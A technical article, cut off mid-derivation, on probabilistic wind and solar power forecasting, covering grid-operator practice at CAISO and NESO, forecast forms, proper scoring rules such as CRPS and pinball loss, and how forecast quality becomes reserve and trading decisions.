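# Probabilistic forecasting of wind and solar power: methods, scores and value to grid operators

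## How grids use wind and solar forecasts, and why single numbers gave way to probabilities

Wind and solar power forecasts predict how much electricity wind farms and solar panels will produce over the coming minutes, hours or days. Grid operators, the organisations that keep a power system running, depend on these forecasts because supply must match demand at every moment and operators cannot increase the wind when demand rises. Electricity traders also depend on them because they sell most power before it is generated.

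For decades a wind or solar forecast was a single number, such as 42 MW from one wind farm at six tomorrow evening. A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for a range of possible outputs. Operators in Britain, Texas and California now use probabilities in some part of their planning, usually alongside the single number. Sweeney, Bessa and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Future of Forecasting for Renewable Energy* that the extra information is useful only if it leads someone to make a better decision.

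### One operating day

California is a convenient example because one organisation, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), runs both the transmission grid and the main electricity auction.

CAISO starts preparing for each day four days ahead, when it simulates the flows on its network overnight and staff look for lines that would overload. Two days ahead, they repeat this and commit the slowest power stations, which can't wait for the next day's auction. This is the first step of unit commitment, the decision about which stations to start, and it relies on demand and weather forecasts that are two days old by the day the stations are needed.

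Under CAISO's *Day-Ahead Market* (2026), the operating procedure in force since May, bidding for the next day closes at 10:00. Prices are due at about 13:00, according to *Off to the races* by the data firm Grid Status. The last hour on sale ends 38 hours after bidding closes, so a wind farm's owner has to decide how much to sell using a weather forecast that reaches at least that far ahead. Software then picks the combination of power stations that meets the demand buyers have bid for at the lowest cost, including start-up costs. Most unit commitment happens in this auction.

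CAISO buys reserve, meaning spare capacity, in the same auction. One kind, called imbalance reserves, covers forecast error. Under its *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026), CAISO compares its day-ahead forecasts of demand, wind and solar with the forecasts for the same intervals in the market that runs every fifteen minutes on the day itself. It then buys enough upward and downward capacity to cover the expected gap in net load (demand minus wind and solar output) at a chosen level of confidence. According to a CAISO slide presentation, control-room staff previously secured this capacity through manual instructions outside the market, which made prices diverge.

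The auction clears enough supply to match buyers' bids, but buyers can misjudge demand, so CAISO next runs a residual unit commitment. This compares the cleared supply with CAISO's own demand forecast and reserves more capacity if the auction fell short. Wind and solar owners must offer exactly their forecast output at this stage. Staff can also raise the target. To set the increase, they calculate the imbalance reserve requirement at the 97.5th percentile, take a percentage of it, and subtract what the auction already bought. The percentage is zero when the expected peak load is below 30,000 MW, 50% between 37,000 and 42,000 MW, and 100% above 42,000 MW. At 15:30 staff meet to review the results and any change in the weather forecast.

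On the day itself the fifteen-minute market corrects whatever the day-ahead plan got wrong, using forecasts that look minutes to hours ahead.

In Britain, station owners choose their own schedules and notify them to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which pays some to generate more and others less until supply matches demand. NESO refreshes its wind and solar forecasts 24 times a day, out to 14 days ahead, according to its *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025). It buys much of its reserve at auction the day before. NESO's *Balancing Reserve Auction Requirement Forecast* starts from a rough requirement and refines it with detailed wind and solar forecasts. In October 2025 NESO moved this auction from 08:15 to 14:00, so its forecasts can use nearly six more hours of weather data. Since 31 March 2026 it has cleared another product, Slow Reserve, alongside this auction.

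The amount varies with the weather. In two worked examples from around the launch of the service in 2024, NESO's amount was about 50 MW below its baseline in one and about 700 MW above it in the other, a gusty storm with thick cloud. A single-number forecast can't produce that adjustment, because it might be the same 42 MW for a farm on both days.

### From a weather model to a grid total

All these forecasts are produced in three main steps. The first is to run a numerical weather prediction model, a program that solves the equations of the atmosphere on a grid of cells. Weather services run a global model and feed its results into finer local ones. In the review by Sweeney and colleagues, the main global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had cells 9 km across, and the UK Met Office's local model had cells of 1.5 km. Because small errors in the starting conditions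 grow, weather services also run ensembles, which are sets of deliberately different forecasts for the same period (a later section explains how they are varied).

The second link is the weather-to-power model. A turbine manufacturer supplies a curve relating wind speed at the hub to output, but the curve alone isn't enough to predict a farm's output, because the weather model gives one wind speed for a cell that may hold many turbines, some in the wakes of others. Forecasters therefore fit a statistical relationship between past weather forecasts and past output, and use the manufacturer's curve mainly when a farm is too new to have a record.

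The fitting also corrects regular errors in the weather forecast, such as wind speeds that are usually too high at a certain site. If forecast weather fronts tend to arrive early or late, the forecaster can include the hours before and after as inputs. If the fronts arrive in the wrong place, including the surrounding grid cells helps.

For the next few hours, statistical models that use live output measurements do better than weather models, which take so long to gather observations and run that their newest data is already out of date. Over very short periods, persistence, the assumption that output will stay at its current level, is hard to beat. Operators blend statistical and weather models as the forecast horizon lengthens.

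The third link is adding up the forecasts for individual sites. Errors at farms far apart partly cancel, so the national total is easier to predict than the output of any one site. Still, NESO traces most of its large wind errors to about 2% of its wind units, all of them offshore. Many small solar installations send the operator no live data, so their output appears only as a drop in demand. Solar output in Britain peaked at 10.8 GW on 28 March 2026, 4.1 GW the next day and 9.5 GW the day after, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). On 29 March the day-ahead demand forecast was wrong by as much as 5.5 GW, and NESO attributed the midday errors to solar.

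### The steep part of the power curve

The power in moving air rises with the cube of its speed. A simplified turbine follows that rule until it reaches its maximum output, at a wind speed of about 12 metres per second, and holds level from there. Between the speed at which the blades start to turn and the maximum, then,

output = capacity × (wind speed ÷ 12)³.

For a 100 MW wind farm and a forecast wind speed of 9 m/s, the formula gives an output of 42.2 MW. If the wind turns out to be 8 m/s, the farm produces 29.6 MW. The wind speed is 11% below the forecast, and the farm delivers 30% less power than its owner planned to sell. As a rule of thumb, a small percentage error in wind speed becomes a percentage error about three times as large in power.

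The same 1 m/s error doesn't affect the power forecast at 15 m/s, since the farm runs at full output either way. At 5 m/s it puts the forecast off by 3.5 MW. In a severe storm, at around 25 m/s, turbines shut down to protect themselves, so an error of 1 m/s can be the difference between full output and none. The uncertainty of a power forecast therefore depends on where the wind speed falls on the power curve, and it changes from hour to hour even if the weather model is equally good throughout.

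The curve also makes the errors lopsided. Suppose the wind has an 80% chance of lying between 7 and 11 m/s, centred on 9. Output then has an 80% chance of lying between 19.8 and 77.0 MW, a range that extends 22 MW below the median of 42 MW and 35 MW above it. This makes the best single forecast ambiguous. If the wind speeds follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the average output is about 46 MW, higher than the median because the high outcomes lie further out than the low ones.

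### Forms a forecast can take

The same farm and the same evening serve to illustrate the terms that the rest of the subject uses.

| Form | Example: the 100 MW farm at 18:00 tomorrow | A use it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 42 MW | A simple schedule |
| Quantile forecast | 20 MW, with a 10% chance of less | Reserve against a shortfall |
| Prediction interval | 20 to 77 MW, with 80% probability | A control-room display |
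| Full distribution | A probability for every range of output from 0 to 100 MW | An offer into the market for one hour |
| Scenario | 24 MW at 17:00, 38 MW at 18:00, 61 MW at 19:00, and so on | Running a battery or starting a slow power station |

The first four can describe each hour separately. Sweeney and colleagues give setting reserve and bidding hour by hour as examples of uses where that is enough. But separate hourly descriptions leave out how one hour relates to the next. Suppose an operator wants to know the chance that the farm stays below its 10% quantile for six hours in a row. If the hours were independent, the chance would be one in a million. If all six hours always fell below the quantile together, it would be one in ten. The actual chance is somewhere in between, and even accurate hourly quantiles cannot determine it. Battery owners, and anyone deciding whether to start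 a station that takes half a day to warm up, mainly need to know how the hours relate.

Scenarios keep the connection, but a useful set may contain dozens or hundreds of paths, and planners can't run a detailed network study on each. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025) suggests picking four paths for national wind from the full set: those with the highest peak, the lowest peak, the earliest rise of more than 5 GW and the latest such rise. Averaging the paths would be simpler, but it would smooth out sudden rises. If half the scenarios have a weather front arriving at 15:00 and half at 19:00, the average shows a gradual rise that appears in none of them.

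These probabilities can also be wrong. In a calibrated forecast, the probabilities match how often things happen, so events with a stated chance of 80% occur about 80% of the time. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how poorly calibrated forecasts make operators overconfident or needlessly cautious when allocating reserve and starting power stations. The next section covers how to measure calibration.

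### Available output and delivered output

A wind farm can produce less than the wind allows. Its turbines may break, or the grid operator may order it to cut output because the lines leading away from it are full, which is called curtailment. The owner may also choose to switch it off when the market price falls below zero, because they would have to pay to generate.

Grid operators curtail large amounts of wind and solar power. By NESO's figures, British wind farms delivered 7.1 TWh in March 2026 and NESO curtailed a further 1.473 TWh, roughly a sixth of what the wind could have supplied. CAISO curtailed 3.4 TWh of wind and solar in 2024, 29% more than the year before, according to *USA* (ESS News, 2026).

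A forecast therefore has to specify which quantity it predicts. Texas rules ask for "production potential", the available output. NESO intends to produce two wind forecasts, one of potential output and one that includes owners' likely reactions to price. A weather-to-power model fitted to raw meter readings, without marking the curtailed hours, will predict too little on windy days. Someone who checks a good forecast of available output against the meter will wrongly conclude that it was bad. NESO's published wind accuracy score avoids the worst of this problem by leaving out any site that received a balancing instruction or withdrew in the half hour concerned, so it does not measure how accurate the forecasts were for those sites.

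### How probabilities arrived

Probabilistic wind forecasts existed by 1978, when Wendell, Wegley and Verholek built a probability distribution of wind speed from past situations that resembled the current one, according to the history by Sweeney and colleagues. But most of the work that followed predicted single values. Jensenius and Cotton predicted daily sunshine two days ahead in 1981, Brown, Katz and Murphy predicted wind power a few hours ahead in 1984, and in 1985 Bossanyi's forecasts beat persistence for wind speed over ten-minute steps. Commercial forecasts went on sale in the early 2000s.

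Probabilistic forecasts of wind *power* date from the same decade. John Bjørnar Bremnes of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute published a quantile method in 2004, and by 2009 Pinson and Madsen were turning weather ensembles into ensembles of power output. The organisers of the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 asked entrants for quantiles instead of single values, which gave researchers a common dataset and a common score. Sweeney and colleagues judged that by 2020 the leading approach for a single site and hour was to build a distribution from many quantile forecasts, though it's hard to separate the competition's influence from that of better software and cheaper computing.

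Grid operators have adopted probabilistic forecasts at different times. By 2015, Texas rules required an hourly probability distribution for the state's total wind output over the next 48 hours, according to slides from the regional reliability body Texas RE (2015). But a survey of the wind industry published in 2016 found very little knowledge of the tools for handling uncertainty. NESO had ensemble-based prediction intervals on its internal dashboards by late 2025 and plans to publish probabilistic forecasts within the year, according to its *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026).

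The size of the fleet now adds pressure, because the same percentage error amounts to more megawatts on a larger fleet. Britain's clean power plan envisages 70 to 79 GW of wind and 45 to 47 GW of solar in 2030. NESO expects total wind and solar capacity to double by then, which implies something like 50 to 60 GW in 2025, and it expects errors in megawatts to grow roughly in step with capacity. Percentage errors are falling slowly. The average day-ahead wind error was 4.58% of capacity in 2025–26, against 4.71% over the previous five years. For a round 35 GW of wind, a 4.58% error is 1.6 GW. If that fleet doubled and the error fell to 4%, a much bigger improvement than the recent one, the average error would still rise to 2.8 GW.

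Averages also hide large errors on individual mornings. NESO's wind forecast error averaged 4.20% in March 2026, lower than usual for March, but it reached 4.3 GW on 5 March.

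## How probabilistic forecasts are scored

NESO's average wind error of 4.58% of capacity is a score for point forecasts. Scoring a probability is harder because one outcome can't show that it was wrong. If the 100 MW farm produces 15 MW on an evening when its forecast gave a 10% chance of less than 20 MW, the forecast may still have been correct. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time.

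### The number each error measure favours

The two usual measures for point forecasts are the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of direction, and the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Because RMSE squares the errors, one error of 20 MW counts as much as four errors of 10 MW.

The two measures also favour different forecasts. The farm's distribution for tomorrow evening has a median of 42 MW and a mean of about 46 MW, but the owner may need to forecast a single value. Raising that value by 1 MW reduces the absolute error by 1 MW if output turns out higher and increases it by 1 MW if output turns out lower. These effects balance when half the outcomes lie on each side, so the median gives the lowest MAE. Squaring gives more weight to large errors, so the few very windy outcomes pull the best forecast up to the mean.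 From the same distribution, the owner would therefore forecast 42 MW to minimise MAE and about 46 MW to minimise RMSE.

Messner, Pinson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, fitted the same simple regression three times to 10,000 hours of output from an Australian wind farm in the 2014 forecasting competition. The three fits minimised squared error, absolute error, and a lopsided penalty that favours the 30% quantile. On the remaining 6,789 hours, the absolute-error model had an MAE of 13.5% of capacity, against 14.3% for the squared-error model, and the two tied on squared error. The quantile model was worst on both absolute and squared error but best on the lopsided penalty, at 5.7 against 6.6 and 7.3 for the other two. A forecast supplier therefore needs to know which score will be used before building the model.

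### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

The simplest check on the calibration of prediction intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. A forecast can have the right coverage and still be wrong. For example, if an 80% interval sits too high, 18% of outcomes might fall below it and 2% above. Coverage would still be 80%, but an operator who bought only enough reserve to cover output down to the lower limit would run short almost twice as often as planned.

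A reliability diagram plots how often an event happened against its stated probability. For an event such as output below 20 MW, the forecaster collects all the hours with a stated probability near 10%, calculates the fraction of those hours in which the event happened, and repeats this for the other probabilities. If the forecast is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. If events given a 90% chance happen 75% of the time, and those given a 10% chance happen 25% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident.

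The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the calibration of a whole forecast distribution. Its value for each hour is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome at or below the actual one. For the 100 MW farm, an output of 20 MW gives 0.1 and an output of 42 MW gives 0.5. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U shape means that outcomes land in the tails too often because the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide, and a slope means they are too high or too low. For a weather ensemble, the rank of the outcome among the ensemble members can be used in the same way.

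A forecaster can easily achieve calibration alone by issuing the farm's long-run distribution of output every hour, whatever the weather. Such a forecast is useless because it lacks sharpness, which is usually measured as the average width of the prediction intervals. *Probabilistic solar forecasting* (Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz, 2023) states the aim as maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and traces this principle to Gneiting's 2007 work with Raftery.

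One study compared day-ahead forecasts of hourly sunlight at seven American stations, fitting the models on data from 2017–2019 and testing them on 2020. A neural network that forces every forecast into a bell curve cut off at the ends gave the narrowest 83% intervals at every station, averaging 215 watts per square metre (W/m²) at Bondville, Illinois. But at six of the seven stations, too many outcomes fell outside its intervals. A second network, which can vary the shape of its distributions, was well calibrated, with intervals averaging 246 W/m² at Bondville. The first network's intervals were narrower partly because they missed too many outcomes, so the second network is the better forecaster.

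### Proper scoring rules

Someone choosing between ten models needs a single number that combines calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule provides one by assigning a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, which the forecaster averages over many hours. If the penalty is badly chosen, forecasters can expect a better score by reporting a forecast that differs from what they believe.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that output will fall below 20 MW. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the expected penalty is 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p, or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by stating that the event is impossible. If the penalty is the squared difference, known as the Brier score, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the 30% they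 believe. It is then 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a stated probability of zero.

A rule with this property is proper. If S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for issuing the distribution P when outcomes really follow Q, a proper rule satisfies

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and a strictly proper rule allows equality only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt to design a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, in 1950.

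An average proper score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, and these parts help diagnose a forecast's weaknesses. Miscalibration is the penalty that correcting the stated probabilities would remove. Discrimination measures how well the forecast tells windy hours from calm ones. Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always states the overall frequency, so it depends only on the outcomes.

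### Pinball loss and CRPS

The pinball loss scores a single quantile forecast. For a forecast x of the quantile at level α, and an outcome y, the penalty is

- α × (y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − α) × (x − y) if the outcome is below it.

For the 10% quantile, the pinball loss penalizes each megawatt of output below the forecast nine times as heavily as a megawatt above it. As with the median, the expected loss is lowest where the expected increases and decreases in loss from raising the forecast x balance. This happens when the chance of a lower outcome is exactly α, so the best forecast is the α quantile. At α = 50%, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

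The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability that output will be x or less, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome was at or below x and 0 otherwise. At each x the squared gap is the Brier score for the event "output will be x or less", and the integral adds these up over all possible outputs. The CRPS is strictly proper, it comes out in megawatts, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

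It is also twice the pinball loss added up over all quantile levels:

CRPS = 2 ∫ pinball(α) dα, for α from 0 to 1.

To see why, replace α by F(x), so that dα becomes f(x) dx, where f is the forecast density. For x above the outcome y, the expression to integrate is then 2 × [1 − F(x)] × f(x) × (x − y). The factor 2 × [1 − F(x)] × f(x) is the rate at which the squared gap [1 − F(x)]² falls as x rises. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the squared gap to (x − y), whose derivative is 1, which leaves the integral of the squared gap. The same steps work for x below the outcome, with F(x)² as the squared gap. Messner and colleagues print this identity without the 2, and the average pinball loss over evenly spaced quantiles is likewise about half the CRPS, so readers who compare scores across papers should check for this factor.

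Here are two forecasts for the 100 MW farm, scored against an actual output of 30 MW.

| Quantile | Wide forecast | Penalty | Narrow forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 MW | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 35 MW | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| 50% | 42 MW | 0.5 × 12 = 6.0 | 42 MW | 0.5 × 12 = 6.0 |
| 90% | 77 MW | 0.1 × 47 = 4.7 | 50 MW | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 |
| Average | | 3.9 | | 4.2 |

Doubling the wide forecast's average gives a rough CRPS of 7.8 MW, and using every quantile level instead of three gives about 8 MW. A point forecast of 42 MW would have scored 12 MW. If the farm had produced 40 MW, the narrow forecast would have scored better, with an average of 0.8 MW against 2.2 MW. Over many hours, the comparison depends on how often outcomes fall outside the narrow range, and the wide forecast will have the lower average if its probabilities are right.

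The interval score adds the pinball losses at the interval's two ends and rescales the sum. For an 80% interval, the score equals the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, so the interval from 20 to 77 MW scores 57 if the output is 30 MW and 107 if it is 15 MW.

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. In the comparison by Gneiting and colleagues, the analogue ensemble, which builds its forecast from the outcomes of similar past days, had a better CRPS at all seven stations than a simple benchmark that ignores the weather forecast. But on the pinball loss for the 92% quantile, the benchmark did better at three of the seven. One likely reason is that the upper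 end of the distribution depends mostly on how much sunlight a cloudless sky would let through, which the benchmark already includes. Which rule to use depends on what errors cost the user, the subject of the next section.

### Skill scores and reference forecasts

A CRPS of 50 W/m² means little until the reader knows how hard the site is to forecast. The skill score therefore compares it with the score of a reference forecast:

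skill = 1 − (score of the forecast ÷ score of the reference).

A forecast's skill is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it matches the reference, and negative if it is worse. Gneiting and colleagues' results at two of their stations show how much skill depends on the reference.

| | Bondville, Illinois | Desert Rock, Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS of the clear-sky benchmark (W/m²) | 82.9 | 37.9 |
| CRPS of the analogue ensemble | 56.2 | 31.5 |
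| CRPS of the best neural network | 50.8 | 28.3 |
| Network's skill against the benchmark | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Network's skill against the analogue ensemble | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The network's errors are much smaller in the desert, but its skill against the benchmark is lower there because the benchmark also does well under mostly clear skies. Against a stronger benchmark, the network's skill at Bondville falls from 0.39 to 0.10.

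For solar point forecasts, the simplest reference is persistence, which repeats either the latest output or the output at the same hour yesterday. Smart persistence instead holds constant the clear-sky index, the ratio of actual output to the output expected under a cloudless sky. If a plant produces 30 MW at ten o'clock when a cloudless sky would give 50 MW, its index is 0.6. If a cloudless noon would give 70 MW, smart persistence forecasts 42 MW for noon. Climatology uses the average of past output, sometimes for the same month and hour, as *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes.

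Nguyen and Müsgens (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, estimated how much the choice of reference forecast affects reported skill, using 4,687 skill scores for point forecasts from 188 papers. They compared each reference with a weighted mix of smart persistence and climatology, allowing for differences in horizon, climate and method. For forecasts one to six hours ahead, reported skill was 52 percentage points higher with plain persistence than with the mix, and 27 points higher with smart persistence. A day ahead, the gaps were 11 and 9 points. They recommend the mix as the standard because it is the hardest reference to beat. That holds for RMSE, but Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, found with South American data that the hardest reference to beat can differ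 between measures.

Probabilistic forecasts should be compared with a probabilistic reference forecast, but researchers don't always use one. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026), which forecasts sunlight over very short horizons, compares the CRPS of its forecasts with the MAE of smart persistence. The units match, because the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, but a forecast can score better in this comparison merely by stating its uncertainty. If the errors of smart persistence follow a bell curve, drawing a bell curve of the right width around the smart-persistence value gives a CRPS 29% below the MAE, with no more information about the clouds.

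Climatology is the obvious probabilistic reference, but the plain version pools measurements from noon and dusk, and from June and December. Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2021), in *A new climatology reference model to benchmark probabilistic solar forecasts*, argue that this makes it too weak for solar, since anyone who knows the time of day can beat it. As a replacement, Yang proposed in *A universal benchmarking method for probabilistic solar irradiance* (2019) using the whole record of measurements to build a separate distribution of the clear-sky index for each time of day. This leaves no settings to choose, such as the number of past days, so each site has nearly a single reference score. Le Gal La Salle and colleagues instead group past measurements by the sunlight that a cloudless sky would have given.

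The benchmark of Gneiting and colleagues in the table above removes the need to choose groups. It pairs each past measurement with its clear-sky value and fits distributions under the single constraint that more clear-sky sunlight must shift the whole distribution upwards. On the data used to fit it, no other forecast that obeys the constraint has a better CRPS. Gneiting and colleagues did not test it directly against the two earlier proposals, so it isn't yet clear how much it improves on those.

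### Comparing scores across studies

Including night hours can change a solar forecast's score without any change in the forecast. Forecasts correctly predict zero output at night, so counting 12 hours of darkness a day halves the MAE. If an 80% interval contains only 70% of daytime outcomes, including an equal number of night hours raises its coverage to 85%, so intervals that are too narrow appear too wide. Night hours don't affect a skill score if the reference forecast also predicts zero at night, but they inflate it if the reference is a climatology that ignores time of day. Gneiting and colleagues scored essentially daylight hours only.

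Most wind studies report errors as a percentage of capacity, while others use average output. An average error of 5 MW at the 100 MW farm is 5% of capacity, but 14% of average output if the farm averages 35 MW.

Skill scores reduce the differences between sites but do not remove them. For forecasts up to an hour ahead, Nguyen and Müsgens found that skill was about 8 points higher in snowy climates than in temperate ones, and 20 points lower in polar ones. Skill also rises with the forecast horizon up to about six hours, because the errors of persistence grow faster than those of the forecasts. For forecasts up to six hours ahead, papers with short test periods tend to report higher skill, which Nguyen and Müsgens link to selective reporting. Their results support using test periods of at least a year.

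Short tests can also pick the wrong model. When Messner and colleagues repeated their comparison on only the first 200 hours, the squared-error model beat the absolute-error model on MAE, reversing the result from the full test. Pinson warned in *Wind Energy* (2013) that forecast errors are correlated in time. Large errors usually follow other large errors, so 200 hours contain far less information than 200 independent cases. The standard check, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by an estimate of that average's random variation, and a careful user increases the estimate to account for the correlation.

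### What averages leave out

Messner and colleagues also tested their forecasts on a practical task, finding hours with zero output in which crews could service a turbine. There were 594 such hours in the test data. The absolute-error model predicted zero output four times and was right once. A crude rule, which predicted zero output whenever the weather model forecast wind below 3 m/s, found 206 of the 594 hours but gave 305 false alarms. The absolute-error model was still right in more hours, 6,193 against 6,096, but never predicting zero output would have been right in 6,195. The model rarely predicted zero because it was built to issue medians, and the median is rarely zero. A maintenance planner needs the probability of zero output and a score for that probability.

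Scoring each hour separately can't reward a forecast for predicting the shape of a ramp. Suppose output jumps from 10 to 70 MW at 13:00, and one forecast has the same jump three hours late while another says 40 MW all afternoon. Over the six hours from 12:00 to 17:00, both have an MAE of 30 MW. The flat forecast has the better RMSE, 30 MW against 42, although only the late one gave the control room warning of a 60 MW jump. Forecasters therefore have separate scores for whole scenarios, which a later section covers.

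The CRPS is insensitive to the tails of a forecast. If forecasts are calibrated normal distributions, the quantile levels below 2.5% and above 97.5% together contribute about 0.6% of the expected score. These levels matter most for reserve, including the 97.5th percentile that CAISO uses. A model could improve the CRPS by several percent and still have worse extreme quantiles. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel show that for any distribution there is another with a different tail and an arbitrarily close expected score, so no proper score can establish that the tail is right.

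### Scoring extremes

Judging forecasters only by how well they did on the worst days is misleading, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows by simulation. The 10,000 simulated outcomes depended partly on a signal and partly on noise, with twice as much variance from the noise. One forecaster knew the signal and issued the correct distribution. Another always issued the long-run distribution. The third knew the signal but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

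| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Deliberately too high | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The exaggerator scores worst by far on all the outcomes but best on the highest 5%. Selecting cases by outcome excludes every false alarm, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster is not penalized for the days when none occurred. A grid operator that scored forecasts this way would favor a supplier who forecast a wind shortage every evening. The distortion fades when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster can then predict the extremes and exaggeration only adds error.

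The threshold-weighted CRPS, in the last column, puts the emphasis on a range of outputs instead of a set of days:

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) × [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx.

An operator worried about shortages could set w(x) to 1 for outputs below 10 MW and 0 elsewhere. The score stays proper because it still counts every hour, including those when the forecast gave a high chance of output below 10 MW but actual output was higher. It is also valid to select hours by the forecast. For example, an operator can check how often a shortage followed when the forecast gave at least a 10% chance of one.

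But weighting doesn't add evidence about extremes. In the simulation, the weighted scores of the correct forecast and the long-run distribution differed by only 0.018 to 0.019. In further experiments, Lerch and colleagues found that tests with weighted scores were generally no better than tests with ordinary scores at identifying the correct distribution. A year of hourly data should contain about 219 hours below a calibrated 2.5% quantile. If those hours come in spells of six to twelve, they represent only about 20 to 40 separate weather events.

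## When a better score means a better decision

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three things people can mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened. Value is the benefit, in money or otherwise, that decision makers gain by using the forecast.

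The previous section was mostly about forecast quality, though proper scoring rules also encourage consistency. A forecast's value can't be measured without a decision that uses it. A forecast of zero solar output at midnight has perfect quality but no value, because grid operators already plan for none.

Better forecasts are usually more valuable, but not always. Murphy warned that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as measured quality rises if a single measure is used to represent all aspects of quality. Twenty years later, Pinson's *Wind Energy* still listed the link between scores and value as an open problem, especially because users may not make the best use of forecasts. For two simple decisions, though, a little algebra gives the exact relationship between score and value.

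### How much reserve to hold

Suppose an operator is buying reserve for one hour tomorrow. Each megawatt costs c to hold, whether or not the operator uses it. If supply falls short by more than the reserve, each missing megawatt-hour costs v. Writing S for the shortfall before the operator calls on any reserve, and q for the reserve held,

cost = c × q + v × max(S − q, 0).

One more megawatt of reserve costs c for certain. It saves v only if the shortfall turns out larger than q. The extra megawatt is therefore worth buying as long as v × P(S > q) is more than c, and the operator should stop when P(S > q) = c/v. In other words,

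best q = the quantile of S at level 1 − c/v.

If reserve costs £10 per MW and a shortfall costs £400 per MWh, c/v is 0.025 and the operator should buy reserve up to the 97.5% quantile. If a shortfall costs £50 per MWh, the operator should buy only up to the 80% quantile. Conversely, an operator who always buys up to the 97.5% quantile, the level in CAISO's procedure, is acting as if a megawatt-hour of shortfall costs 40 times as much as a megawatt of reserve.

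Wind is only one part of S. Pinson's analysis combines its distribution with those of demand forecast errors and of the output lost when power stations or lines fail. Suppose wind and demand errors are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 80 and 60 MW. The total then has a standard deviation of 100 MW (the square root of 80² + 60²), and its 97.5% quantile is 196 MW. Adding the separate 97.5% quantiles, 156.8 and 117.6 MW, would give 274 MW, which is too much because the two errors rarely reach their extremes in the same hour. So no fixed quantile of the wind forecast gives the right reserve, and the operator needs the whole wind distribution.

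### How much energy to sell

A wind farm owner faces a similar trade-off in the day-ahead auction. *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis, 2007) showed how owners can use the forecast distribution to earn more in markets that penalise deviations from the amount sold.

Say the day-ahead price is £60 per MWh. If the farm delivers more than the owner sold, the surplus earns only £50 per MWh, a loss of s = £10 compared with selling it the day before. If it delivers less, the owner has to buy the missing energy at £90, a loss of d = £30. For output Y and sales x,

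revenue = 60 × Y − s × max(Y − x, 0) − d × max(x − Y, 0).

The owner can't influence the first term. Selling one more megawatt-hour avoids the loss s if output turns out above x, and adds the loss d if output turns out below it. These balance when s × P(Y > x) = d × P(Y < x), which gives

best x = the quantile of Y at level s ÷ (s + d).

With these prices the level is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. For the 100 MW farm and its evening forecast from the first section, the 25% quantile is 29 MW, below the median of 42 MW and the mean of about 46 MW. The expected loss from imbalances in that hour is roughly £250 if the owner sells 29 MW, £315 for 42 MW and £360 for 46 MW, so selling the mean, which is the best forecast by RMSE, loses the most.

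According to *Wind Energy*, Bremnes produced the first version of this solution in 2004. It is a form of the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller chooses how many copies to buy when unsold copies and missed sales cost different amounts. The owner also needs a forecast of s and d, because nobody knows the imbalance prices when bidding closes. The formula fails in markets that settle surplus and deficit at the same price. In those markets, selling an extra megawatt-hour is profitable whenever the imbalance price is below the day-ahead price, however much the wind farm produces, so an owner who cared only about average revenue would sell as much or as little as the rules allow.

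### From one user's cost to the CRPS

The operator's cost is a pinball loss with a constant added:

c × q + v × max(S − q, 0) = c × S + v × (pinball loss of q at level 1 − c/v).

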